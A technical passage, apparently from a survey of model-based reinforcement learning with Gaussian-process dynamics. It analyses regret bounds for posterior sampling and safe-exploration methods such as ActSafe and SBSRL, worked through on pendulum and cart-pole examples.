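This equation replaces optimism in the argument. An individual draw may be too pessimistic, but the errors cancel on average over all draws. The expected loss is again the expected difference between $J_r(\pi_n,f_n)$ and $J_r(\pi_n,f^*)$, which the simulation lemma bounds by the distance between $f_n$ and $f^*$ along the trajectory.

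Earlier proofs put both $f_n$ and $f^*$ in a confidence band with a width factor of order $\sqrt\gamma$. The sum of squares contributed another factor of $\sqrt\gamma$, so the regret was proportional to $\gamma$. Flynn and colleagues instead use the fact that, at a pair chosen before the episode, $f_n$ and $f^*$ are independent Gaussian variables with the same mean and the same standard deviation $\sigma_{n-1}$. Their difference therefore has a standard deviation of only $\sqrt2\,\sigma_{n-1}$ in each coordinate, however large $\gamma$ is.

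The agent does not visit pairs chosen in advance, though. The draw $f_n$ determines its policy, and $f^*$ determines where that policy leads. The proof therefore has to bound the difference at all pairs at once. As in the Bayesian band of Lederer and colleagues, a grid with $M$ points makes this possible at the price of a factor of order $\sqrt{\ln M}$. That factor replaces $\sqrt\gamma$, and the regret becomes

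$$R_N=O\!\Big(T\sqrt{d_z\,\gamma\,NT\,\ln(NT)}\Big).$$

The proof handles the gaps between grid points by *chaining*. It uses a sequence of grids, each with half the spacing of the one before, and connects a point on the first grid to any pair $z$ through the nearest points on the finer grids. Each refinement multiplies the number of possible steps, but the ratio of the largest step to the typical step grows only with the square root of the logarithm of that number, while the typical step shrinks geometrically. The sum of the largest steps from all grids is therefore finite, and it is small if the first grid is already fine.

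Chaining requires only that the kernel be bounded and Hölder continuous, meaning that it changes by at most a constant times some power of the distance. Earlier proofs of this kind assumed that functions drawn from the Gaussian process have bounded derivatives. This usually requires a kernel that is four times differentiable, which rules out Matérn kernels with $\nu\le2$. Chaining covers all of these kernels, including the rough one with $\nu=1/2$.

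Like other Bayesian guarantees, this one holds on average over the prior, but not necessarily for a particular pendulum. For fixed dynamics the equation above no longer holds, and Flynn and colleagues leave open whether a bound of the same order does. An implementation also has to approximate both sampling an entire function and finding the best policy for it.

They tested the prediction on a navigation task in the plane with four inputs, running 100 episodes of 20 steps with 20 random seeds. The theory predicts that regret grows like the number of steps to the power 0.5 for the squared-exponential kernel, up to logarithms, and to the powers 0.72, 0.79 and 0.90 for Matérn kernels with $\nu$ of 5/2, 3/2 and 1/2. The measured curves followed these rates closely, although the task is small and a match over 2,000 steps does not prove a rate. For $\nu=3/2$, the older bounds, which are proportional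 to $\gamma$, would grow with the power 1.07, faster than the total reward at stake, so they give no useful guarantee for this kernel.

### States without a limit

Noise leaves a gap in all of these bounds. The maximum information gain $\gamma$ is a maximum over all pairs the agent could visit, and Gaussian noise can push the pendulum to any speed with some tiny probability. Under a squared-exponential or Matérn kernel, pairs that are far enough apart have almost no similarity, so every measurement could add as much information as the first. Then $\gamma$ grows in proportion to the number of measurements, and even a bound with $\sqrt\gamma$ no longer shrinks relative to $N$.

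Flynn and colleagues close the gap by showing that the states the agent visits almost certainly stay in a small ball. They assume that each episode starts near the origin. If the state at some step lies in a ball of radius $\rho$, the next state is $f^*$ evaluated at a state-action pair whose state is in that ball, plus noise. Under a bounded kernel, $f^*$ has a limited standard deviation everywhere, so enlarging the ball only adds more points where $f^*$ could take an extreme value. The largest value of $f^*$ over the ball grows like $\sqrt{d_z\ln\rho}$, so increasing the radius from 10 to 1,000 raises it by a factor of only 1.7.

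A single radius of order $\sqrt{d_z\ln(NT)}$ is therefore enough for every step of every episode, except with probability at most $2/(NT)$. The constant is large. For the pendulum's three inputs, the theorem gives a radius of about 900 after 2,000 steps. The large constant matters less than it might seem because the regret bound uses the average information from the states the agent visits rather than the maximum over the ball.

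The argument requires the Gaussian process to model the next state itself. If the process instead models the change in state, as in the pendulum example, the radius can increase at every step. The radius would still grow only roughly in proportion to $T$, up to logarithmic factors.

Curi and colleagues also bound the visited states, but their bound relies on a Lipschitz constant $L$ and its radius grows like $L^T$, where $T$ is the length of one episode. With $L=1.2$, this factor is 38 after 20 steps and 9,100 after 50. (Flynn and colleagues instead describe the growth as exponential in the total number of steps.) Kakade and colleagues use an expected information gain without restricting the states, and give explicit rates only for a finite number of features.

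### The bounds side by side

In 2019, Chowdhury and Gopalan proved bounds, which Flynn and colleagues restate, for both optimism and posterior sampling. The proofs assume that the state space is bounded and that the value function, the expected future reward from each state, has a Lipschitz constant $\Lambda$. The optimistic algorithm must be given such a constant, and Curi and colleagues note that it generally grows at least in proportion to $T$.

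The table leaves out logarithms and the state dimension. Its entries for Matérn kernels assume that the visited states are bounded. Here $\gamma_{\text{ep}}$ is the maximum information gain within a single episode.

| Algorithm and source | Assumption about $f^*$ | Order of the regret bound | Matérn kernels with sublinear regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| LC³, Kakade and colleagues | Fixed, bounded norm | $T^{3/2}\gamma\sqrt N$ for $\gamma\ge T$ | $\nu>d_z/2$ |
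| Optimism, Chowdhury and Gopalan | Fixed, bounded norm | $\Lambda\,\gamma\sqrt{NT}$ | $\nu>d_z/2$ |
| H-UCRL, Curi and colleagues | Fixed, bounded norm | $C^T\,T^2\gamma^{(T+1)/2}\sqrt N$ | $\nu>T\,d_z/2$ |
| SOMBRL, Sukhija and colleagues | Fixed, bounded norm | $\gamma^{3/2}\sqrt N$ for fixed $T$ | $\nu>d_z$ |
| Posterior sampling, Chowdhury and Gopalan | Gaussian-process draw | $\Lambda\,e^{\gamma_{\text{ep}}}\sqrt{\gamma NT}$ | $\nu>2$ |
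| Posterior sampling, Flynn and colleagues | Gaussian-process draw | $T^{3/2}\sqrt{\gamma N}$ | All |

For the pendulum with 20 steps per episode, $\nu$ must be greater than 1.5 for LC³, 3 for SOMBRL and 30 for H-UCRL. The theoretical ranking does not indicate which algorithm to use, because LC³ has the best bound for fixed dynamics but no practical solver, while H-UCRL and SOMBRL have worse bounds but working implementations.

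Nobody knows whether $\sqrt{\gamma N}$ is the best possible rate for Bayesian regret. Flynn and colleagues point to the simplest special case, in which the agent makes one choice per episode from a one-dimensional range. In that case, the best achievable Bayesian regret is known to be of order $\sqrt N$, up to a logarithmic factor, even for kernels whose information gain grows faster than logarithmically.

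## Keeping every plausible model within the safety limit

With the speed limit back in force, the agent can no longer try whichever policy might turn out best. The plausible set may contain one model in which a fast swing peaks at 5.9 radians per second and another in which it peaks at 7. The agent can afford to be hopeful about the reward, but for the cost it has to plan for the least favourable model. It may therefore run a policy $\pi$ in episode $n$ only if

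$$\max_{f\in\mathcal M_{n-1}}J_c(\pi,f)\le d .$$

The proof that this pessimistic rule is safe takes two lines. If the model is calibrated, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every plausible set contains $f^*$. In that case

$$J_c(\pi_n,f^*)\ \le\ \max_{f\in\mathcal M_{n-1}}J_c(\pi_n,f)\ \le\ d\qquad\text{for every episode } n .$$

The first inequality holds because $f^*$ is one of the models in the maximum, and the second holds because the agent runs only policies that pass the test.

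This proof does not use the norm bound $B$, the information gain or the Lipschitz constants, which matter only for showing that the model is calibrated. The agent can choose any of the passing policies. It must know the cost function and the distribution of the noise, since $J_c$ averages over the noise. It must also find the maximum exactly, which is the hardest of these requirements.

### A policy to start with

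Before the first episode, the rule rejects every policy for an episode of 20 steps, even one that leaves the motor off. With $B=2$ and a prior that predicts no change in speed, one plausible model adds 2 radians per second at every step, whatever the torque, so a pendulum that starts at rest would break the limit on the fourth step. Reducing $B$ does not solve this, because gravity alone can change the speed by 0.49 radians per second per step. $B$ therefore has to be at least 0.49, and at that value the worst case still breaks the limit on the 13th step. A better prior mean helps more. If the agent subtracts the predictions of a physical model, $B$ only has to cover that model's errors.

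The two main papers assume different kinds of safe seed. As and colleagues assume a set of policies that are safe on the true system. Vignola and colleagues make the stronger assumption that at least one policy has cost at most $d-\Delta$, for some margin $\Delta>0$, under every model the prior allows. An engineer's hand-tuned controller may meet only the first assumption, because it can be safe on the true system before the agent can confirm this from its model. The agent then has to run the controller without confirmation at first, since the rule alone would permit no policy. Under the stronger assumption, and with intersected bands, the seed policy also passes the test in every later episode, so the agent always has a policy to run.

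### Why chasing reward is not enough

Suppose the task penalises torque, and the agent can choose among three policies. Leaving the motor off earns 0 and passes the test. Gentle swings also pass and earn between −3 and −1, depending on the model. A full swing-up would earn 10 but fails the test, because the agent does not know the motor's strength well enough to rule out exceeding the speed limit.

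An agent that maximises reward leaves the motor off in every episode. So does an optimistic agent, because gentle swings earn only −1 even under the most favourable model. Data from gentle swings would reveal the motor's strength and might get the swing-up approved, but neither agent collects that data. The regret proof for optimism fails here at its first step because it requires the best policy to be among the agent's options, and the safety rule has removed that policy. Thompson sampling has the same weakness (As et al.).

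Their algorithm, ActSafe, ignores the reward at first. For a fixed number of episodes it picks the approved policy that promises the most uncertain trajectory:

$$(\pi_n,f_n)=\arg\max_{\pi\ \text{approved},\;f\in\mathcal M_{n-1}}\ \mathbb E_{\pi,f}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\|\sigma_{n-1}(z_t)\|\Big].$$

The planner therefore evaluates each policy under two plausible models, the one most favourable for reaching unfamiliar states and the one that predicts the highest cost. In the example, the agent tries gentle swings straight away because it would soon have nothing left to learn from a motionless pendulum. After the exploration phase, the agent maximises reward among the policies it has approved by then.

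Exploration enlarges the approved set because the gap between a policy's worst-case cost and its true cost depends on $\sigma_n$ along its trajectory. As the uncertainty shrinks, the worst case drops, which leaves room in the budget for somewhat bolder policies. The formal version of ActSafe adds a policy $\pi$ if it is close enough to a policy $\pi'$ that the agent has already approved:

$$\max_{f\in\mathcal M_n}J_c(\pi',f)+D(\pi,\pi')\le d .$$

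Here $D$ is a very cautious bound on how much the cost can change because the two policies act differently. For 20 steps, noise of 0.1, Lipschitz constants of 1 and a cost of at most 1 per step, two policies whose torques always differ by $x$ have $D=4020\,x$. If $\pi'$ uses half of the budget of 0.1, the torques of $\pi$ may differ from those of $\pi'$ by at most 0.000012. The agent also cannot compute $D$ exactly, because $D$ is an average over trajectories of the true system.

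The practical version drops $D$ and applies the pessimistic rule to each policy directly. The two-line proof covers this direct test, so safety does not depend on the justification As and colleagues give, which is that every policy approved this way also belongs to the formal safe set. That is not true in general, because a policy can pass the direct test and still be far from every policy approved earlier.

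Even unlimited exploration may not reach every safe policy. A car can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but a gradual change from one policy to the other passes through policies that hit the obstacle. If the seed policy passes on the left, the agent may never gather the data needed to show that passing on the right is safe. Vignola and colleagues therefore compare their final policy only with policies connected to a seed by a continuous path of safe policies.

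Pure exploration also reduces reward while it lasts. Vignola and colleagues' algorithm, SBSRL (Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning), is a less drastic remedy. The agent maximises reward under the mean model from the first episode, but it must choose a policy whose expected total uncertainty exceeds a threshold. This requirement has no effect if the most rewarding approved policy already meets it. Once no approved policy meets it, the agent stops exploring.

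### Stable regions and filters for actions

Earlier work applied the same pessimism to states or single actions instead of whole policies. Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017) defined safety as stability, which for a pendulum balanced upright means never falling. They used a Lyapunov function $v$, which is zero at the upright position and positive everywhere else. If one step lowers $v$ at every state where $v\le c$, the pendulum never leaves that region and eventually comes to rest upright. The true next state is unknown, so the agent requires the highest plausible value of $v$ after the step to be lower than the current value. It checks this at grid points, with a margin derived from Lipschitz constants to cover the states between them. Very close to the upright position, $v$ is smaller than the margin, so the test must exclude a small neighbourhood.

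The agent then takes measurements at the points in the region where it is most uncertain, updates its policy and enlarges the region. The experiment simulated a pendulum without process noise. The motor was too weak to recover the pendulum beyond a certain angle, and the prior model assumed too small a mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown considerably and still lay within the true one. The experiment used a width factor of 2 instead of the theoretical value. A factor of 2 gives high confidence at each state separately, but not at all states together. The grid limits the method to small systems, since 100 points per coordinate make 10,000 points for the pendulum, which has two coordinates, and 100 million for the cart-pole, which has four.

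Curi and colleagues (2022) used a filter to separate safety from performance. Any learning algorithm can train the main policy. Before the agent acts, the filter replaces its chosen action with the closest one from which a backup policy could still keep the system safe under every plausible model. If no such guarantee holds for the current state, the backup policy takes over. The backup policy is trained entirely in simulation, against an adversary that chooses each next state from the range the plausible models allow. During operation, the filter only has to look one step ahead.

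The filter had no safety violations in tests on controlling an aircraft's pitch and on Half-Cheetah with a speed limit, which ran for 100 episodes of 1,000 steps each. On the pitch task, it was the only one of four methods without any. The models were ensembles of five neural networks, so their calibration was an assumption. As and colleagues object that a filter can lead to arbitrarily bad exploration, because nothing directs the main policy towards data that would relax the filter.

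Wendl and colleagues developed the idea further in their algorithm SOOPER, which uses a safe prior policy as its backup. At every step, the agent adds the cost incurred so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the proposed action and then following the backup. If the sum reaches the budget, the backup takes over. During training, the simulated episode ends at that point, so the main policy learns to avoid triggering the backup when it can get more reward without it.

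With noisy dynamics, this does not guarantee that the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode, although their theorem states that it does. Suppose each torque has a 1 percent chance of leading to a state from which even the backup incurs a cost of 9.9. The expected cost of one torque is 0.099, just below the budget of 0.1. If nothing goes wrong, the cost so far is still zero, so the agent is allowed to take the same risk again. Over 20 torques, the expected cost is about 1.8, eighteen times the budget. The agent could avoid this by deducting the expected cost of each risk from the budget when it takes the risk, whether or not anything goes wrong.

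All these methods except the stability regions assume that someone resets the system between episodes. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* removes this requirement for systems such as drones, which have to learn along one continuous trajectory by replanning as they go.

### Looking for the worst model

No known method efficiently finds the exact maximum over a plausible set of functions. Optimistic planning has the same problem, but there, missing the most favourable model may lose some reward, while a pessimistic planner that misses the least favourable model may approve an unsafe policy. If the highest cost a search finds is 0.08, the true maximum could still be higher, so the search does not give the agent the upper limit it needs.

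Wendl and colleagues get an upper bound on the cost by calculating it under the mean model and adding a penalty at every step. The penalty is a multiple of $\|\sigma_n\|$, much like the bonus that SOMBRL adds to the reward. The bound is valid if the multiple is large enough, and ordinary planners can handle it. But with the weight of 1,800 from the SOMBRL example, a standard deviation of only 0.001 in each of the cart-pole's four coordinates would add 3.6 to the cost of every step, so no policy would meet a budget of 0.1.

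In their Gaussian process experiments, As and colleagues simulated several trajectories for each plan and took the highest cost among them. They drew the next state from the posterior at each step, independently of earlier steps, so the errors partly cancel. If $\sigma_n$ for the speed is 0.1 at each of 20 steps, a model at the edge of a band with $\beta_n=2$ can be off by 4 radians per second at the end. Among 30 trajectories with independent errors, the largest deviation in one direction is typically about 0.9. But if the motor is slightly stronger than expected, the predicted speed is wrong in the same direction at every step. An error of one standard deviation per step adds up to 2 radians per second, more than any of the 30 trajectories is likely to show.

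### Sampling whole models

SBSRL draws complete functions instead, so that each simulated motor has the same properties throughout. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Before learning, draw $M$ models from the Gaussian-process prior.
2. After each episode, clip every model to the new band. Where a model lies above the band, lower it to the upper edge, and where it lies below, raise it to the lower edge.
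3. Reduce the budget from $d$ to $d-\Delta_\zeta$.
4. Run only policies whose expected cost is within the reduced budget under all $M$ clipped models.

A computer cannot store an entire random function, but the planner only needs its values at the pairs it simulates. It can draw the first value, treat it as an exact measurement, draw the next value given the first, and so on.

For the method to be safe, at least one of the $M$ models has to lie within a small distance $\zeta$ of $f^*$ everywhere. Clipping a model to a valid band never moves it further from $f^*$. For example, if the band for the change in speed runs from 0.30 to 0.69, clipping lowers a sampled value of 0.90 to 0.69, which is closer to every value in the band. By the simulation lemma, the expected cost under the close model differs from the expected cost under $f^*$ by at most $\Delta_\zeta=\sqrt{d_s}\,T^2C_{\max}\zeta/\sigma$,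 so a policy within the reduced budget for that model is within the full budget for $f^*$. The agent checks every model, so it does not need to know which one is close. The argument can fail if the band does not contain $f^*$ or if no model is close, so safety holds in all episodes with probability at least $1-2\delta$.

Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues proved a theorem in *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (2025) that gives the number of models this takes. The theorem uses the probability $e^{-\phi(\zeta)}$ that one coordinate of a draw from a zero-mean prior stays within $\zeta$ of zero everywhere, where $\phi$ is the *small-ball exponent*. The draw has to be close to $f^*$ instead of zero, which is less likely. For a single standard normal variable, the density at $h$ is $e^{-h^2/2}$ times the density at 0. Similarly, for a Gaussian process,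 moving the target from zero to a function of norm at most $B$ multiplies the probability by at least $e^{-B^2/2}$.

Since all $d_s$ coordinates have to be close at once, their probabilities multiply, and one draw succeeds with probability at least

$$p=e^{-d_s(B^2/2+\phi(\zeta))} .$$

All $M$ draws fail with probability at most $(1-p)^M$. This is below $\delta$ if

$$M\ \ge\ \frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-p)}\ \approx\ \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{p} .$$

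The true dynamics are a fixed function here and need not come from the prior. Prajapat and colleagues contrast this with scenario optimisation, an older sampling method that assumes the samples and the true system share one distribution. Draws from the prior usually have an infinite norm, but this does not affect the proof, which only requires their values to be close to those of $f^*$.

For two coordinates, $B=2$ and $\phi=5$, the exponent is $2(2+5)=14$, so a draw succeeds with probability of about one in 1.2 million. With $\delta=0.05$, the algorithm needs about 3.6 million models, whereas Vignola and colleagues used 30.

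| Coordinates | $B$ | $\phi$ | $\delta$ | Models needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 0.05 | 3.6 million |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 0.001 | 8.3 million |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 0.05 | 535 million |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 0.05 | 79 billion |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 0.05 | 4.3 trillion |

Even the first row is too favourable for the pendulum. If the prior standard deviation is 1, a draw is within $\zeta$ of zero at a single pair with probability about $0.8\,\zeta$, so $\phi=5$ requires a $\zeta$ of at least 0.008. With 20 steps, noise of 0.1 and a cost capped at 1 per step, $\Delta_\zeta$ would then be about 48, but an episode can cost at most 20. To leave at least half of the 0.1 budget, $\zeta$ must be below 0.000009. The exponent $\phi$ is then at least 11.9, and the bound requires more than 3 trillion models.

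Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is a conservative worst case and report that far fewer samples suffice in practice. With 30 models and $\phi=5$, the theorem guarantees only about a 1 in 40,000 chance that at least one model is close to $f^*$. Thirty models look more reasonable if we suppose that $f^*$ is itself a draw from the same distribution. A policy fixed in advance would then have at most a 1 in 31 chance of incurring a higher cost under $f^*$ than under all 30 models. But the planner chooses its policy because it does well on those 30 models, so the real chance is higher.

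### Experiments on the pendulum and the cart-pole

Both papers test their algorithms with Gaussian processes on simulated swing-up tasks. In both, the planner subtracts a large penalty from the score of any plan that exceeds the budget, which discourages violations but doesn't rule them out.

For ten episodes, As and colleagues used ActSafe purely to explore. They then used the learned model to plan the swing-up. The cart-pole had a cost budget of 0.75 and incurred a cost at every step the cart was more than 0.5 from the centre. ActSafe incurred no cost during learning, while the mean-only version and OPAX, which explores in the same way as ActSafe but without a safety limit, both did. Plots of the pendulum's angle and speed suggest that ActSafe covered the permitted states about as thoroughly as OPAX. The paper gives five random seeds as its default in the description of its camera-image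 experiments, and gives no separate number for the pendulum and cart-pole experiments.

OPAX and the mean-only version both ended with a higher reward than ActSafe. OPAX's lead overstates the reward lost to caution, because OPAX could learn from states that a safe agent must avoid even if it knows $f^*$ perfectly. The mean-only version had to meet the same safety limit under its best guess of the dynamics, so its lead better measures the reward lost to uncertainty.

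Vignola and colleagues ran SBSRL, ActSafe and a mean-only version with five seeds each. Unlike the mean-only version, SBSRL stayed within the safety limits in every episode, and it came close to the best possible reward. On the pendulum, SBSRL also learned faster than ActSafe with three or five episodes of pure exploration. If the exploration threshold was too high, no policy could meet it, and the agent soon behaved as if there were no threshold. A very low threshold slowed learning.

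The limits differed somewhat from those in the ActSafe paper. The cart could move up to 1.5 from the centre, and the pendulum's cost was its speed, with a limit of 6. That limit must have applied to each step, not to the episode total that the theory uses, because a total of 6 would not let the pendulum turn far enough to reach the top.

The main runs drew each step independently instead of using the sampling method from the theorem. ActSafe also draws steps independently, so this made the comparison fair. A separate test compared three ways of sampling, with 30 models and five seeds each.

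| Sampling method | Final reward, pendulum | Final reward, cart-pole | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models from the prior, clipped | −190.3 ± 1.1 | −274.8 ± 1.2 | None |
| New models from the posterior after each episode, clipped | −195.6 ± 7.0 | −275.1 ± 1.1 | Cart-pole only |
| Independent draw at every step | −185.5 ± 2.6 | −274.8 ± 1.2 | None |

The violations on the cart-pole were small. Their reported mean and standard deviation are possible only if one of the five seeds produced all of them and exceeded the limit by about 0.13 in its worst trajectory.

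These results are only weak evidence that 30 samples are enough. If one run in three were unsafe, five runs without a violation would still occur about 13 percent of the time. At the 95 percent level, the five runs rule out only violation rates above 45 percent.

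## How many episodes safe learning needs

An agent that always runs its seed policy stays safe but learns nothing new. A theorem about safe learning therefore also has to bound the number of episodes the agent needs before its policy is nearly as good as a benchmark policy. The benchmark can be the best policy overall if there is no safety limit, but an agent with a limit may be unable to match even the best safe policy, because it may have no safe way to find out that this policy is safe.

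### A good policy out of reach

Suppose the designer allows policies to differ only in the maximum torque for the swing-up. The seed policy leaves the motor off, and the cost budget is $d=0.1$.

| Maximum torque | What the pendulum does | Expected cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hangs still | 0 | 0 |
| Weak | Swings gently | 0 | 1 |
| Medium | Reaches the top, but the motor cannot catch it there, so it falls | 0.65 | 4 |
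| Strong | Rises and stays up | 0 | 10 |

A pendulum that falls from the top passes the bottom at about 6.3 radians per second. It spends about 0.2 seconds above the limit, for a total cost of 0.65 with steps of 0.05 seconds. The strong torque is safe and earns the most reward, but an agent that raises the torque gradually has to stop below the medium range. With a good kernel, the agent might generalise well enough from gentle swings to approve the strong torque directly, but no theorem guarantees this.

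As and colleagues therefore compare their agent only with policies in a *reachable safe set*. It starts with the seed policies, $\mathcal R_0$, and grows in steps:

$$\mathcal R_h=\mathcal R_{h-1}\cup\{\pi:\ J_c(\pi',f^*)+D(\pi,\pi')\le d-\varepsilon\ \text{ for some }\pi'\in\mathcal R_{h-1}\}.$$

Here $D$ is the cautious bound from the previous section on how much the cost can differ between two policies, and $\varepsilon$ is how accurately the agent learns each policy's cost. In the example, no step can skip the medium torques, because every torque between $\pi'$ and $\pi$ is closer to $\pi'$ than $\pi$ is and so would have to be safe too.

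Vignola and colleagues use a continuous path of policies from a seed instead of steps. Every policy on the path must have a true cost of at most $d-\xi$, where the margin $\xi$ is slightly larger than $\varepsilon$.

Under either definition, the result depends on which policies the designer allows. If the agent could also adjust how hard the motor brakes during a fall, it might first learn to brake on gentle swings and then raise the torque. With that braking, the medium torques would be safe, and the agent could reach the strong torque.

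### ActSafe's theorem

The theorem states how long ActSafe's initial exploration phase has to last. Let $N$ be the smallest number of episodes with

$$\frac{N}{\gamma_N\,\beta_N^4}\ \ge\ \frac{(H+1)\,T^6\,C^4\,\kappa}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad \kappa=\frac{d_s\sigma_0^2}{\ln(1+\sigma_0^2/\sigma^2)},$$

where $H$ is the number of expansion steps, $\sigma_0^2$ the largest prior variance, and $C$ a constant that contains the caps on reward and cost. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every episode is safe. After $N$ episodes, the approved policy with the highest worst-case reward loses at most $\varepsilon$ compared with the best policy in $\mathcal R_H$.

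The exponents come from using the simulation lemma twice. Let $U$ be the largest expected total uncertainty, $\mathbb E\sum_t\|\sigma_n(z_t)\|$, of any approved policy. By the lemma, the agent's predictions of cost and reward for these policies are wrong by at most $TC\beta U$. To make $U$ small, the agent always runs the policy that promises the most uncertainty. The real trajectory may be less informative than the planned one, though, and bounding that difference takes the lemma again, with another factor of $TC\beta$. On the real trajectories, the total uncertainty per episode averages at most $T\sqrt{\kappa\gamma/N}$, by the same counting argument as in the unconstrained case. Multiplying the three gives

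$$\text{error}\ \le\ T^3C^2\beta^2\sqrt{\frac{\kappa\gamma}{N}} .$$

Setting this to $\varepsilon$ and solving for $N$ squares every factor. The agent needs $N$ episodes for each of the $H$ expansion steps and another $N$ to learn the final set accurately.

For the pendulum, we assume 20 steps per episode, two state coordinates, noise of 0.1, and caps of 1 on the reward, the cost and the prior standard deviation. We also assume that the agent makes one expansion step and aims for $\varepsilon=1$, and that $\gamma=10$ and $\beta=7$ throughout.

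| Factor | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| $H+1$ | 2 | One expansion step and the final round |
| $T^6$ | 64 million | Two uses of the simulation lemma and one sum over steps, squared |
| $C^4$ | 34 | The caps on reward and cost, and the number of coordinates |
| $\kappa$ | 0.43 | Conversion of information into variance |
| $\gamma\beta^4$ | 24,010 | Information gain and width of the band |
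| $1/\varepsilon^2$ | 1 | The average error shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$ |

The product is about $4.5\times10^{13}$ episodes, which is too low. The theorem defines $C$ as $(1+\sqrt{d_s})$ times the largest cap, but the proof also divides by the noise level $\sigma$, as the simulation lemma requires. With the proof's constant, $C^4$ is 10,000 times larger and the bound is $4.5\times10^{17}$. At one second per episode, running that many would take about the age of the universe. The conference version (ICLR 2025) and the preprint by As and colleagues have the same exponents, and both omit the division by $\sigma$ in the theorem.

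These numbers assume an easy case, $\varepsilon=1$. With a budget of $d=0.1$, $d-\varepsilon$ is then negative, so no policy ever joins the reachable set and the theorem compares the agent only with its own seed. Any expansion requires $\varepsilon$ below 0.1, and lowering it from 1 to 0.05 multiplies the bound by 400.

One expansion step is also far too few. For $\varepsilon=0.05$ and the Lipschitz constants of the previous section, a step can change the torque by at most 0.000012, so changing it by 1 takes about 80,000 steps. With both corrections, the bound is about $7\times10^{24}$ episodes.

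Holding the information gain $\gamma$ at 10 is also optimistic, because even a linear kernel with three inputs can reach 57 over $4.5\times10^{13}$ episodes.

### What so loose a bound is good for

Such numbers can't be used to plan an experiment. As and colleagues explored for ten episodes in their Gaussian process experiments. Their results are consistent with the theorem, which gives only an upper limit on the number of episodes needed, so learning can be much faster. But the results don't support the theorem, because almost any outcome after ten episodes would be consistent with it.

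The theorem does establish that, for every system that satisfies the assumptions, exploration under the pessimistic rule ends with a nearly optimal reachable policy. This was not obvious, since an agent that maximises reward can stay stuck at its seed forever. As and colleagues believe they were the first to prove both safety and a finite number of episodes for model-based learning with continuous states and actions.

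The individual factors in the bound are less informative than they look. Halving the noise to 0.05, for example, makes the bound about 12 times larger, but only because the simulation lemma gets weaker as the noise decreases.

Safety does not depend on $N$. An agent that stops exploring after ten episodes may miss a better policy, but it still runs only policies that pass the pessimistic test.

### A stopping rule instead of a fixed number

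SBSRL decides from its data when to stop exploring. Its threshold for a policy's expected total uncertainty under the mean model is

$$\frac{\varepsilon\,\sigma}{2\,G\,T\,\beta_n},$$

where $G$ is the larger of the caps on reward and cost. When no approved policy meets this threshold, the agent stops and returns the approved policy with the highest reward under the mean model.

The threshold is exactly low enough for the optimality proof. Once every approved policy is below it, each policy's predicted reward is within $\varepsilon/2$ of its true reward, by the simulation lemma. The returned policy has the highest predicted reward of the approved policies, so its true reward is at most $\varepsilon$ below the best true reward among them.

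It remains to show that the agent has approved all reachable policies by then. Suppose it has not. Then there is a path from a seed to a reachable policy that the agent has not approved. Somewhere on this path, an approved policy and an unapproved one are arbitrarily close together. The agent knows the cost of the first to within $\varepsilon$ and the cost of the second almost as precisely. Since the second has a true cost of at most $d-\xi$, it should have passed the test, which is a contradiction. This argument does not count steps along the path, so the bound contains no factor $H$.

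The theorem of Vignola and colleagues guarantees that the agent stops after at most $N$ episodes, where $N$ is the smallest integer with

$$N\ \ge\ C'\,\frac{\gamma_{NT}^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

and $C'$ depends on the horizon, the caps, the noise, $\delta$ and the number of coordinates. Inserting the pendulum numbers into the proof, with $\delta=0.05$, gives $3.8\times10^{17}$ episodes, almost the same as ActSafe with one expansion step. For $\varepsilon=0.05$ the bound is $1.5\times10^{20}$, however many expansion steps ActSafe would need. Here too, $\varepsilon$ has to be below the budget, or no policy counts as reachable.

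An easy system may let the agent stop sooner, but it would still need millions of episodes. With $\varepsilon=1$, the threshold is 0.00036 for the whole episode. After $m$ measurements with noise $\sigma$, the standard deviation is at least about $\sigma/\sqrt m$ everywhere, even if all the measurements were taken at the same pair. Reaching the threshold therefore takes at least 63 million measurements, or 3 million episodes, as long as $\beta$ is 7.

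The rule also requires the planner to establish that no approved policy meets the threshold. If the search misses one that does, the agent would stop too early, which would reduce reward but not safety. Vignola and colleagues call the theoretical threshold difficult to estimate. In their experiments, they treat it as a tuning parameter and keep it fixed across episodes.

### The extra factor of γ

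Optimistic learning without a safety limit needs about $\gamma^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. For the pendulum numbers with $\varepsilon=1$, the bound is about 1.4 billion episodes. The safe bounds have a third factor of $\gamma$ because of the gap between planned and real uncertainty.

For an optimistic agent, one use of the simulation lemma is enough, and the average loss is proportional to $\beta\sqrt\gamma/\sqrt N$. A safe explorer selects its policies by the uncertainty they promise under a model. For SBSRL, the proof guarantees only that the real trajectory delivers a fraction $1/(1+\lambda)$ of what the mean model promised, with

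$$\lambda=\frac{\sqrt{d_s}\,T\,\beta_n}{\sigma}$$

when $k(z,z)\le1$. For the pendulum $\lambda$ is about 1,980, so a plan that promises 0.00036 may deliver only 0.00000018. The additional $\beta$ turns the average error into $\beta^2\sqrt\gamma/\sqrt N$. Since $\beta^2$ grows like $2\gamma$, the number of episodes grows like $\beta^4\gamma$, or $\gamma^3$.

The safety limit therefore causes the additional factor only indirectly, by forcing the agent to seek uncertainty for its own sake. SOMBRL, which has no safety limit but adds a bonus for uncertainty under the mean model, has the same factor.

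### Which kernels the theorems cover

Since $\gamma$ grows with $N$, the condition $N\ge C'\gamma_{NT}^3/\varepsilon^2$ can be met for every $\varepsilon$ only if $\gamma^3$ grows more slowly than $N$. Vignola and colleagues assume this explicitly. ActSafe's theorem needs the same assumption, because $\gamma\beta^4$ grows at the same rate as $\gamma^3$. Without it, the required $N$ may not exist.

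For a Matérn kernel with $d_z$ inputs, $\gamma$ grows like $N^{d_z/(2\nu+d_z)}$ when $T$ is fixed. The condition becomes

$$\frac{3d_z}{2\nu+d_z}<1\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad 3d_z<2\nu+d_z\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \nu>d_z .$$

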